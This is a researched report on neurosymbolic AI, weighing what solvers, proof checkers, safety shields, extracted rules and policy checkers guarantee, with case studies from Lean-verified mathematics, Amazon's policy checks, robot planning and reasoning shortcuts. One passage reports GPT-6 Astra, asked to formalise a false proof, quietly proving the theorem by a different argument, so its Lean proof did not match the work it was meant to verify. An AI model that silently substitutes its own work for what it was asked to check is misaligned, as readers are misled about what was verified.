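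*Learning Symbols for Trustworthy AI* (Alur, 2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, describes a medical system of this type. A network forecasts six measurements, such as a patient's platelet count, and a program uses them to calculate the SOFA score, which doctors use to diagnose sepsis. Alur says components written in ordinary programming languages have "100% accuracy". This is true of a correctly written formula for the score, but the forecasts that go into it can still be wrong.

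In another of Alur's examples, a system identifies leaves by combining a neural network with GPT-4, which supplies botanical knowledge. GPT-4 is itself a neural network, so a system can have the same layout and be called neurosymbolic without doing any exact reasoning.

### Translating a question into logic

Logic-LM, a 2023 system from the University of California, Santa Barbara, answers questions written in ordinary language. A language model translates the question into logical formulas, and a solver (a program that derives conclusions from formulas) works out the answer. The system then puts the result back into words.

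Alur gives the example of a short story in which Cristina has two daughters, Sheila and Diana. Diana's father is Jonathan, and Ruth's son Jeremy has an uncle Jonathan. When asked how Ruth and Sheila were related, ChatGPT replied that the text established no connection. In the neurosymbolic version, GPT extracts the family relations from the story, and logical rules then derive that Sheila is Ruth's niece.

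A correct solver guarantees that the answer follows from the formulas. The story doesn't state that Jonathan is Sheila's father, so to reach "niece" the solver needs an extra rule such as "sisters have the same father", which is false for some half-sisters. ChatGPT was wrong that there was no connection, but the solver's answer is certain only for someone who accepts the extra rule. Because this design writes the rule down, a reader can find it and object to it.

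Nothing guarantees that the translation itself is correct. The sentence "Only members may enter" means that everyone who may enter is a member, so it doesn't establish whether Ana, who is a member, may enter. If the model instead writes that every member may enter, the solver will prove that she may. Every step of the proof is valid, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the original sentence.

Logic-LM sends the solver's error messages back to the language model so that it can correct its formulas. This helps with formulas that the solver can't run, but the mistranslation about members runs without an error. Contradictory formulas are also dangerous, because in classical logic any statement follows from them. A designer can guard against this by having the solver check whether the formulas are consistent before it answers.

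### Checking each answer before using it

In a propose-and-check system, the model can use any method to produce its answer, as long as the answer comes with something a separate program can check. If we ask for the factors of 8,051 and the model answers 83 and 97, we only need to multiply them to check the answer. For a mathematical theorem, the model writes a formal proof for a proof assistant such as Lean to check.

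The blog post *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* calls such evidence a certificate and compares it to a tax return, which shows the calculations behind the amount owed. An auditor can check the return without repeating the search for the best way to file. Showing that one answer is correct is often much easier than proving that a system will always answer correctly, so this design is practical even for models far too large for today's verification tools.

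If the checker is correct, every answer it accepts meets the formal statement of the task. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so it holds after retraining, on unfamiliar inputs and even if someone has tampered with the model. However, the formal statement may not express what the user wanted. A certificate also needn't explain how the model found the answer. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,051, but doesn't show why the model tried them.

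The model isn't guaranteed to produce an acceptable answer. The blog post points out that a rejection leaves the user without a clear alternative. The system can try again, and if each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 97% of the time. But the model may be unable to solve some problems, and then it could keep trying forever. An aircraft in bad weather can't wait for another attempt, and it may have no safe default action.

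Retries also make mistakes in the checker more serious. Suppose a model is right in 1% of its attempts at a hard problem, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong even though the checker rejects 99% of wrong answers. For this reason, a proof assistant gives much stronger evidence than a handful of software tests or a second language model judging the first.

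### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a program that stops a learned system from taking actions that would break a safety rule. Engineers generate it from requirements written in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "until" (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations of Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*). The shield can check the network's chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe, changing as little as possible. Alternatively, it can remove unsafe actions beforehand, so that the network chooses only from safe ones.

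A shield has to check the later consequences of an action as well as the immediate ones. Suppose a warehouse robot moves a whole number of squares per step and can change its speed by at most one square per step. It is travelling at speed 2, with five free squares between it and a wall. Speeding up to 3 wouldn't cause an immediate crash, but it would make one unavoidable, because the robot would need 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 squares to stop. Staying at speed 2 would require only 2 + 1 = 3 squares, so the shield replaces a choice of speed 3 with speed 2.

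We can prove that if the robot starts with enough room to stop, this shield will keep it from ever hitting the wall, whatever the network does. The shield allows only moves that leave the robot enough room to stop. After any such move, the robot can slow down by one, which again leaves enough room, so it always has an allowed move.

The proof assumes that the robot brakes as described and that its distance from the wall is measured correctly. If a sensor reports six free squares when there are five, the shield will allow the robot to speed up and crash. On a wet floor, the robot may need more room to stop than the shield allows for. The proof doesn't cover a person who steps into the robot's path unless the engineers included moving people in their description.

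A shielded robot may stay safe without finishing its job, like a drone that keeps switching to its safe fallback. Renkhoff and colleagues describe an optional signal that shows the network when the shield has replaced an action, so the network can learn to make better choices.

### Extracting rules from a trained network

All these designs leave the network's weights as hard to understand as before. D'Avila Garcez proposes a "neurosymbolic cycle", in which engineers train the network a little, extract rules from it, reason about them, put the corrected knowledge back into the network, and continue training. One way to extract rules is to run the network on many inputs and fit a decision tree to its answers. Each path through the tree is an if-then rule, such as "if the applicant owns a home, approve the loan".

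Researchers measure how well the rules describe the network by their fidelity, which in its simplest form is the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Fidelity is different from accuracy, since rules that copy all of a network's answers, including its mistakes, have perfect fidelity. Suppose a network that approves or rejects loans is right 90% of the time, and the extracted rules agree with it on 95% of applications. On each of the other 5%, either the network or the rules must be right, but not both, so the accuracy of the rules could be from 85% to 95%.

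Suppose we prove that the rules never approve a loan for anyone under 18. If the bank uses the rules to make its decisions, the proof applies to every applicant. If it keeps using the network, a child's application could still be approved in the 5% of cases where the network disagrees with the rules. The 95% agreement rate may also change after retraining, which Stan and colleagues call surrogate drift. Papazov and colleagues' proof about their extracted addition rules likewise didn't automatically cover the network.

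D'Avila Garcez argues that extracted rules can apply beyond the training data. A network might learn from pictures of a few towers that if X is taller than Y, and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. Once someone has extracted this as a general rule, it applies to any number of towers of any height. He says reasoning with such rules is "correct by design".

I think this is right about the reasoning but not about the rules. Suppose a network is given the facts that rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, and the extraction program produces a rule of the same form. The rule fits all the data, but it implies that rock beats paper, which is false. So someone still has to show that an extracted rule is true.

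### What is guaranteed, and where can errors enter?

The table assumes that the symbolic software itself has no bugs.

| Design | Guarantee | Where error can still enter |
|---|---|---|
| Rule added to the training loss | None for any particular output, unless a layer also enforces the rule | Outputs can break the rule, and those that obey it can be wrong |
| Network feeding a logic program | The program applies its rules exactly to the network's readings | Misread inputs, inaccurate or dependent probabilities, approximations, false rules |
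| Language model translating for a solver | The answer follows from the formulas | Mistranslations, contradictions, false background rules |
| Model proposing answers to a checker | Every accepted answer meets the formal statement | A formal statement that doesn't match the question; the system may also find no answer |
| Shield | No action breaks the safety rule, provided the system starts in a safe state | Faulty sensors, a wrong description of the surroundings, dangers that the rule leaves out |

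## Do symbolic checkers work for mathematics, code and written rules?

Mathematics is the best place to test systems in which a model proposes answers and a program checks them, because mathematicians can state a theorem exactly and a proof assistant can check every step of its proof. Programmers can specify much of what their software should do, but rarely all of it. Company policies and reports are even harder to check, since someone first has to turn ordinary sentences into logic.

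### What does a Lean-checked proof certify?

A Lean file contains a formal statement of a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks the proof, allowing only a fixed list of logical moves. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file.

A reader still has to check that the proof has no gaps and that the statement means what it should. Authors can skip a step by writing "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, or add their own axioms. A statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because there are no such primes. Such mistakes are common enough that the Reservoir page for *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's library of open problems written in Lean, asks the public to fix wrongly formalised statements. Another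 project on Reservoir instructs its AI reviewers to look for statements that are trivially true.

Checking the statements of theorems usually takes much less work than checking their proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten research results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with proofs in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript is 249 pages long and that the Lean code contains no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, one file lists the twelve main statements and the axioms each proof uses. A reader who trusts Lean therefore only has to compare those statements, and the definitions behind them, with the manuscript's claims.

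### From AlphaProof to 722 manuscripts

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, searches for proofs directly in Lean. A language model suggests a step, and Lean either rejects it or works out what remains to be proved. The system tries many sequences of steps and trains on those that succeed. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

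OpenAI's 2026 systems work in a different order, formalising arguments only after finding them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then formalised them in Lean. The company followed the same order in September for its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the solution took about 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification.

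On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 had a Lean proof and 216 did not.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 in a day.

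Specialists are also short of time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof.

The release also doesn't show how often the model fails. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for every family of results. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked the company to publish the failures too. The manuscripts deserve more trust if the model usually reports that it is stuck than if it often produces convincing but false proofs that somebody has to filter out.

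### Does the model need a checker to be right?

Systems that write proofs in ordinary language have caught up with those that work in Lean, at least in the number of problems solved at the 2025 olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems under exam conditions, without internet access, code or other tools. Three former medallists graded its proofs. Google DeepMind also solved five with a version of Gemini that worked in ordinary language, and the company Harmonic solved five with a system that wrote formal proofs in Lean.

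Evidence from research problems supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's model found the ten August results before it formalised any of them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the October results came from one agent answering one prompt. Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

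This weakens the claim that neural networks need symbolic components to reason well, but checkers may still have helped. A model that uses no tools in an exam may have learned from proofs that a checker had marked, and OpenAI has not explained its training in detail. A company can also use failed formalisations to decide which results not to publish.

Even if a model is usually right without a checker, people need to know which results they can trust. Suppose 95% of the 216 main results without a formal proof are correct. Then about 11 are wrong, but nobody knows which. A mathematician who wants to build on any of the 216 has to check it first, which can be a lot of work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that without expert review it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct. With a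 Lean proof, the mathematician can check the statement and let the computer check the rest.

That only helps if the proof is public. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Outsiders can't check the claim for now, though it may well be true.

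### A correct proof of a different argument

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to verify. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this false proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean:

- The expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)².
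- Neither factor is negative for these values of x.
- The product therefore can't be negative either.

Setting x to 0 shows the mistake. The original expression equals 1, but the claimed factorisation gives (−1) × 1 = −1. The second line is also false, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square can't be negative and x + 1 is at least 0. Astra used the correct factorisation in its Lean proof, which Lean accepted. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the proof Astra was supposed to translate is still wrong.

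Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version requires the first m + 5, so it proves a weaker result, because a function can have small fourth derivatives and very large fifth ones. In another step, both the bound and the argument differ.

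They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, readers can rely on the Lean version for the final theorem but not for the paper's lemma, which Lean has not checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that removing every ambiguity from mathematical writing, as a faithful translation requires, is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, a problem no program can solve in general. This result, like others of its kind, concerns the worst case and doesn't measure how often AI systems mistranslate ordinary papers.

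### Can models write code and prove it correct?

Suppose we specify only that a sorting program's output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof assistant will confirm that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A sorting specification is easy to get wrong even though everyone knows what sorting means.

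In 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications in three languages. Models had to write both the code and the proof for each one. They succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which checks programs written in Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas Lean proofs usually have to spell out more of the steps. But the problems also differed between languages, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the language.

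Verina, a 2025 benchmark by Ye, Yan and colleagues, gave models 189 tasks. For each one, a model had to turn an English description into a Lean specification, write the program, and prove the program correct. The best model wrote sound and complete specifications, which accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, for only about half the tasks. It completed fewer than 5% of the proofs in one attempt.

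Today's models are much better at Lean, so these success rates are probably out of date. When a proof fails, the checker rejects it and the user knows that something is missing, but the checker can accept a faulty program if the specification is too weak.

Translating mathematics into formal statements has the same problem. In 2022, Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex perfectly translated 25% of a set of competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. Codex is long obsolete, and the tasks are too different to compare this figure with Verina's. But in both tests the model often got the formal statement wrong, which a proof checker can't detect.

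### How does Amazon check answers against a policy?

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that tests a chatbot's answers against written rules. It works in three steps:

1. A language model turns a policy document into variables and formal rules, which the customer can review and correct.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and the answer into statements about those variables.
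3. A solver works out whether the answer follows from the rules and the facts in the question.

*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) lists some rules this service produced for finance. One is `(= currentRatio (/ currentAssets currentLiabilities))`, which means a company's current ratio equals its current assets divided by its current liabilities. If the question gives assets of $300 million and liabilities of $200 million, an answer of 1.5 is valid and 1.2 is invalid. If the question doesn't give the liabilities, the solver can only report that 1.5 is possible. The service can also report that the facts contradict the rules, or that its translations disagree.

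The solver takes the facts as given. If the liabilities are $250 million but the language model misreads them as $200 million, the solver will confirm a ratio of 1.5 instead of the correct 1.2.

The rules a symbolic checker uses can be wrong too. Nihill, in *AWS’s Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, illustrates automated reasoning with the argument that sharks don't live on land because sharks are fish and no fish live on land. The conclusion is true, but the rule that no fish live on land would also prove that mudskippers don't, although these fish spend much of their time out of the water. Byron Cook, who leads the Amazon group behind the technology, told Nihill that it is less helpful in ambiguous situations. He also said it could give customers a record of the reasoning that others can check.

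Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is a maximum rather than an average. A 2025 paper on the method by Bayless and colleagues, who work at Amazon, reported soundness above 99%, meaning that the system very rarely approved a statement that didn't follow from the rules. That is the most important error to avoid, but soundness doesn't measure how many correct answers the system approves. A system that approved only one in ten correct answers would still be perfectly sound if it approved no incorrect ones.

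Bayless and colleagues reach such high soundness by translating each statement several times and checking whether the translations are logically equivalent. This catches random errors but is less likely to catch a misreading that several language models share.

### Rules that nobody enforces

VERAFI, a system that Akinfaderin and Subramanian built at Amazon Web Services, answers questions about companies' financial reports. It has more than 80 formal rules, but no solver applies them to the answers. Instead, the system puts rules into the language model's prompt as guidance, and in the published prompt they appear only in plain English. The model can ignore or misapply them, so they guarantee nothing about an answer.

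With the rules, 94.7% of the answers were factually correct, compared with 90.4% without them. Most of the improvement over simpler systems came from giving the model a calculator, a Python interpreter and web search. These tools raised the score to 90.4%, from 52.4% for a system that had the model answer from retrieved documents.

The gain from the rules may also be due to chance. The shares of questions for which each search method found a relevant document are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test had only 21 questions. If so, the gain of 4.3 percentage points is less than one question. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the answers and may have made mistakes.

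One of the rules defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. Suppose a company earns $15 million in a year when its assets grow from $100 million to $200 million. Its return is 10% by this definition, but 7.5% if net income is divided by year-end assets. Analysts use both definitions, so a solver that enforced the rule would reject an answer that many of them consider correct.

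### Which errors do the checks miss?

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps an expert in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. Before a language model writes anything, logical rules check whether the expert's notes contain the required information. For example, if the notes mention a safety-critical term, they must also include the type of failure and a risk category. After the model has written its text, other programs compare it with the notes.

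To test these programs, Sigloch and Benzmüller planted false details in real reports and removed important information from others. They ran each part of the system 100 times. The check on the expert's notes found every missing item, but it covers only the model's input. The checks on the generated text missed the following shares of errors.

| What the program checks | Invented content missed | Omitted content missed |
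|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 17% | 10% |
| Key phrases | 24% | 10% |
| Whole statements | 28% | 35% |

In the first row, the computer probably missed some errors because it didn't find every date in the text. It can compare two dates exactly, but it finds them using written patterns that don't cover every way of writing a date. Sigloch and Benzmüller acknowledge that the results depend on how much the patterns cover.

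A program can't compare whole statements in this way, so HAIMEDA measures how similar they are, partly with a neural network that represents their meanings as numbers. The sentences "The pump failed because of a worn seal" and "The pump failed because of a worn valve" are very similar but may have different consequences for an insurance claim. We should expect the system to miss about three in ten invented statements.

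These figures come from planted errors, which may be easier or harder to detect than those a model makes by itself. Judging the system also requires the rate of false alarms, because a program that flagged every sentence would catch every invented one.

The expert needed about 30% less time per report with HAIMEDA, based on three reports written with it and three without, though this sample is too small to estimate the saving precisely. Writing took half as long, but the final review took twice as long, so the automatic checks didn't replace his own checking.

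### Do more layers of checking help?

In November 2026, InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reported on a benchmark of six layers of checks for systems that turn text into structured records. The layers included voting among several outputs and asking the model to correct itself. These two methods only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy.

Like abstention, withholding records raises accuracy without adding right answers. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 records right, even a perfect filter leaves the user with only those 800. InfoQ therefore recommends tracking the yield, here 80%, as well as accuracy. To increase the yield, engineers have to improve the original extraction or find the missing information elsewhere.

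Simple deterministic checks outperformed paid models in this test, and the article recommends replacing generation with exact lookups where possible. For example, a system could take a customer's address from a database instead of having a model copy it from a letter. The lookup can correct a wrong address as well as flag it, provided the database is up to date.

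## Do symbolic components help when their inputs come from images and sensors?

A database lookup works on symbols that somebody has already entered, but a camera delivers only brightness values, so a network has to identify the digit, leaf or traffic light before any rule can apply. A rule can't correct the network's misreading of an image, but it can reduce how much the network has to learn.

### When does a written rule beat a learned one?

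In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025), Richards, Yaros and colleagues, most of them at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), compared pairs of systems built around the same kind of network. In each pair, one network learned the whole task, while the other learned only to output symbols, from which a program in the probabilistic logic language Scallop worked out the answer. The researchers then attacked both systems with small adversarial changes to their inputs, using full knowledge of the network and the program.

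In the table, a system that falls from 90% accuracy to 45% under attack has lost 50%. The ranges cover different Scallop settings.

| Task | Accuracy, network alone | Accuracy, hybrid | Lost under attack, network alone | Lost under attack, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 handwritten digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8% | 5% |
| Add 5 handwritten digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99% | 10–11% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31% | 7–9% |
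| Sort photographs into 10 classes | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97% | 94–97% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60% | 68–79% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66% | 81–87% |

The gap between the hybrid and the network alone is largest for sums of five digits. The network alone had to learn 46 possible totals, some of which it hardly ever saw. With random digits, a total of 22 comes up 6% of the time and a total of 0 once in 100,000. The hybrid had to learn only the ten digits. Its accuracy on sums of two, three and five digits was 98.6%, 97.8% and about 96.5%, almost exactly what we would expect if it read each digit correctly 99.3% of the time and then added without error.

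Counting 3s and 4s is a better test of robustness because the hybrid and the network alone started out about equally accurate. The hybrid lost much less accuracy under attack. When fog, blur and similar effects degraded the images, its accuracy fell by 13% to 15%, compared with 28% for the network alone.

The advantage disappeared when the rules were less exact than arithmetic. The hybrid classified photographs by using its network to detect 11 properties, such as wings, hooves and antlers, and then looking up the class in a table. It was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the network alone, and its confidence was less well calibrated. The table may be part of the reason. It distinguishes deer from horses only by antlers, so it would classify a correctly described female deer, which normally has none, as a horse. It distinguishes cats from dogs only by retractable claws, which few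 photographs show.

Hybrids also needed less training data, but only on some tasks. With 5% of the data, the hybrid got 92% of three-digit sums right, while the network alone got 18%. On the photographs, the hybrid scored 30% and the network alone scored 41%.

For spoken words, Richards and colleagues also measured the gap in accuracy between groups of users who were well and poorly represented in the training data. The gap was 6.5 percentage points for the network alone, 2.6 for one hybrid, and 11.2 for a second hybrid that differed from the first only in how many lines of reasoning Scallop considered. The researchers give no margins of error, so this is weak evidence that hybrids treat users more equally.

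PNNL later tried a method called ISED for identifying aircraft seen from above. Scallop needs a program whose output changes smoothly with the network's output, but ISED can use an ordinary program. It samples possible readings, runs the program on each, and uses the results to estimate how to adjust the network's weights. Ly, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence*, report 89.7% accuracy for the hybrid and 92.1% for an ordinary network on one set of images, and 91.1% and 92.5% on another. The hybrid therefore made about 30% more errors on the first set and 19% more on the second. But an analyst can trace its wrong identifications to the attributes that the network misread. Ly and colleagues also automated much of the rule-writing by generating rules from plain-language descriptions.

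All these tasks are small. In *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025) write that difficulties with scaling and training limit such methods to "simplistic problems". Mayur Naik is one of Scallop's creators, so this criticism comes from someone who builds such methods.

### How much does planning help a robot?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera pictures and a command in words and outputs a robot's movements. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared π0, an open VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, with a hybrid. Both controlled a simulated robot arm that played the Tower of Hanoi with blocks instead of disks.

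| System | Single move | Three blocks | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 99% | 95% | 78% |
| VLA told only to play the game | 87% | 34% | 0% |
| VLA told each move of a perfect plan | 59.6% | 0% | 0% |

In the hybrid, one network locates the blocks, a conventional planner works out the moves, and small networks trained for particular skills carry them out. A solver inferred the rules of the game from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves by looking for what must be true before each move and what changes afterwards. People still supplied part of the knowledge by labelling the moves and marking how the demonstrations connected. The VLAs trained on 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete games with three blocks.

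On three blocks, the hybrid's greater skill at moving a single block could account for nearly the whole gap, leaving little for planning to explain. The game takes seven moves. If each move succeeds independently 99% of the time, the robot finishes 93% of games, and at 87% it finishes 38%. The actual rates were close to these, at 95% for the hybrid and 34% for the VLA. Duggan and colleagues likewise blame the VLA's failures mainly on imprecise movements, not on moves in the wrong order. The VLA that received a perfect plan did even worse, because it was clumsier.

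A game with four blocks takes 15 moves, and here the plan mattered more. At a success rate of 87% per move, the VLA should have finished about 12% of games, but it finished none. It had never seen a game with four blocks and began with the moves for three. The VLA with the perfect plan made the same mistake. When told to put the first block in the middle, it carried the block to the right. The hybrid's planner works for any number of blocks, and its skills followed the plan.

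The experiment compares two complete designs, so it can't isolate the effect of the symbols. The hybrid's skill networks received only the positions of the relevant blocks relative to the robot's gripper, which makes precise movement easier with or without a planner. The VLA's standard training software also applied a conversion meant for a different kind of data, although Duggan and colleagues say switching it off didn't change the overall pattern. They describe 50 test runs per task, which can't produce a success rate of exactly 95%.

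Gary Marcus, a long-standing advocate of hybrids, welcomed the study in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. He says it "very much vindicates" Apple's puzzle study, which argued that models' reasoning breaks down on longer problems. That reading is hard to reconcile with the failures, which came mostly from clumsy movements. Marcus also cautions that the hybrid is purpose-built and that the neurosymbolic approach is only a starting point.

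Poor results from one VLA don't show that all VLAs will do poorly. In *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, raised a VLA's success rate from 17.3% to 97.6% on a standard set of long simulated tasks. The method's name, Physical Relational Credit Assignment, suggests that training used relations between objects, so symbols may have played a part, although the finished model takes only pictures and text as input.

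Other hybrids have also beaten purely neural systems. *NS-VLA* (2026) chooses a symbolic step and lets a network carry it out. In a pilot test, it completed 57.9% of the same set of long tasks after the first step, compared with 25.0% and 40.9% for two kinds of ordinary VLA. These scores aren't comparable with those in *PRICE the Action Chunks* because the conditions differ. The system in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) tracks which actions are currently possible and prevents the model from choosing any other. With this help, open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters outperformed larger ones that chose actions directly from pictures.

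DARPA's ANSR programme aimed at missions more demanding than stacking blocks. According to Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a project page whose title closely resembles the programme's, hybrids should benefit engineered systems, but such claims "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". The undated page describes the need for the project, not its results. Vanderbilt researchers, including the former ANSR manager Sandeep Neema, also build hybrid agents that defend computer networks. In a status report on SoS-VO, a security research website, they claim that these agents cope better with attackers who adapt, but they give no figures, and the agents don't have to interpret images.

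### How can wrong readings give right answers?

In Pathfinder, another of the PNNL tests, the task was to decide whether a line joins two dots in a picture. The hybrid's network marked the locations of dots and the connections between neighbouring pixels, and a program then looked for a path between the dots. The hybrid answered correctly about 73% of the time, the same as a network alone. But Richards and colleagues plotted the marked dots and connections and found that they bore little relation to the picture. The network was switching a single dot on or off, in the same region of every image, which made the program answer yes or no. Under attack, the hybrid lost at least 97% of its accuracy, compared with 71% for the network alone.

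A neuro-symbolic system can learn a reasoning shortcut, which is a wrong mapping from inputs to symbols that still satisfies the rules and gives the right answers in training. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues showed in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) that shortcuts can arise even when the rules are correct and the training data covers every case.

Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and a program computes their "exclusive or", which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. We train the network only on the final answers, and it learns to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

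| True digits | Network's reading | "Exclusive or": correct / computed | "And": correct / computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / **1** |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / **0** |

The system always gives the right "exclusive or", so more examples of the same kind can't correct how it reads the digits. If we reuse its readings in an "and" rule, which should give 1 only when both digits are 1, the answers for (0, 0) and (1, 1) are wrong.

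Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts by listing every way to read the inputs and keeping those that always give the right answer. If the network reads both digits together, it can give each of the four pairs any of four readings, which makes 4⁴ = 256 ways. Two readings of each pair give the right "exclusive or", so 2⁴ = 16 ways always give the right answer, and 15 of those are shortcuts. If the same small network reads each digit separately, only four ways remain: correct, swapped, always 0 and always 1. Of these, only the correct and swapped readings always give the right answer, which leaves one shortcut.

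Addition allows fewer shortcuts. If one network reads each digit separately, it can get 6 from a pair of 3s only by reading a 3 as a 3. Marconato and colleagues ran experiments on addition with every pair of digits. They found shortcuts in 83% to 100% of the models that could read the digits together, depending on the method, and in none of the models that had to read them separately.

A self-driving car may have a rule to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops, but its explanation will include a light that isn't there. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive at a pedestrian because the network reports a red light instead.

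The system also identified concepts poorly in tests on real road scenes. It had to report 21 concepts, such as whether the road was clear, and logical rules linked these to actions such as stopping or turning left. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 71 out of 100 for actions but only 39 for concepts.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview they updated in August 2026, that a hybrid with a shortcut can still be useful. It can be just as accurate on its original task, and if it enforces its rules, it still obeys them. But its readings may be useless for another task, and nobody can rely on them as an explanation. An analyst who traces a misidentified aircraft to the system's "wing shape" attribute therefore needs evidence that this attribute responds to the wings.

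### What does it cost to prevent shortcuts?

The most direct remedy is to have people label the concepts as well as the answers. For 1,000 road scenes, that means 21,000 concept labels (21 per scene) on top of 4,000 action labels (four per scene). In the driving test, concept labels raised the concept score from 39 to 61 but lowered the action score from 71 to 68. Bad labels limited the benefit because annotators had often missed the concepts that matter for left turns, and the network learned to miss them too.

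A second task can work as well as labels. In the example with 0s and 1s, if the same network reads each digit separately and has to get both "exclusive or" and "and" right, only the correct reading of the digits gives the right answers. The 2023 study includes a similar experiment with a small selection of digit pairs. Models trained only on sums had concept scores of about 0, but those trained on both sums and products scored 98 to 100. This needs no labels for individual digits, but someone has to find a second task that uses the same concepts and collect its answers.

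Engineers can also require the network to reconstruct the image from the labels it assigns to the digits. This discourages it from giving two different digits the same label, because the label would then not determine which digit to draw. It doesn't prevent the network from consistently swapping the labels of two digits, because a swap loses no information.

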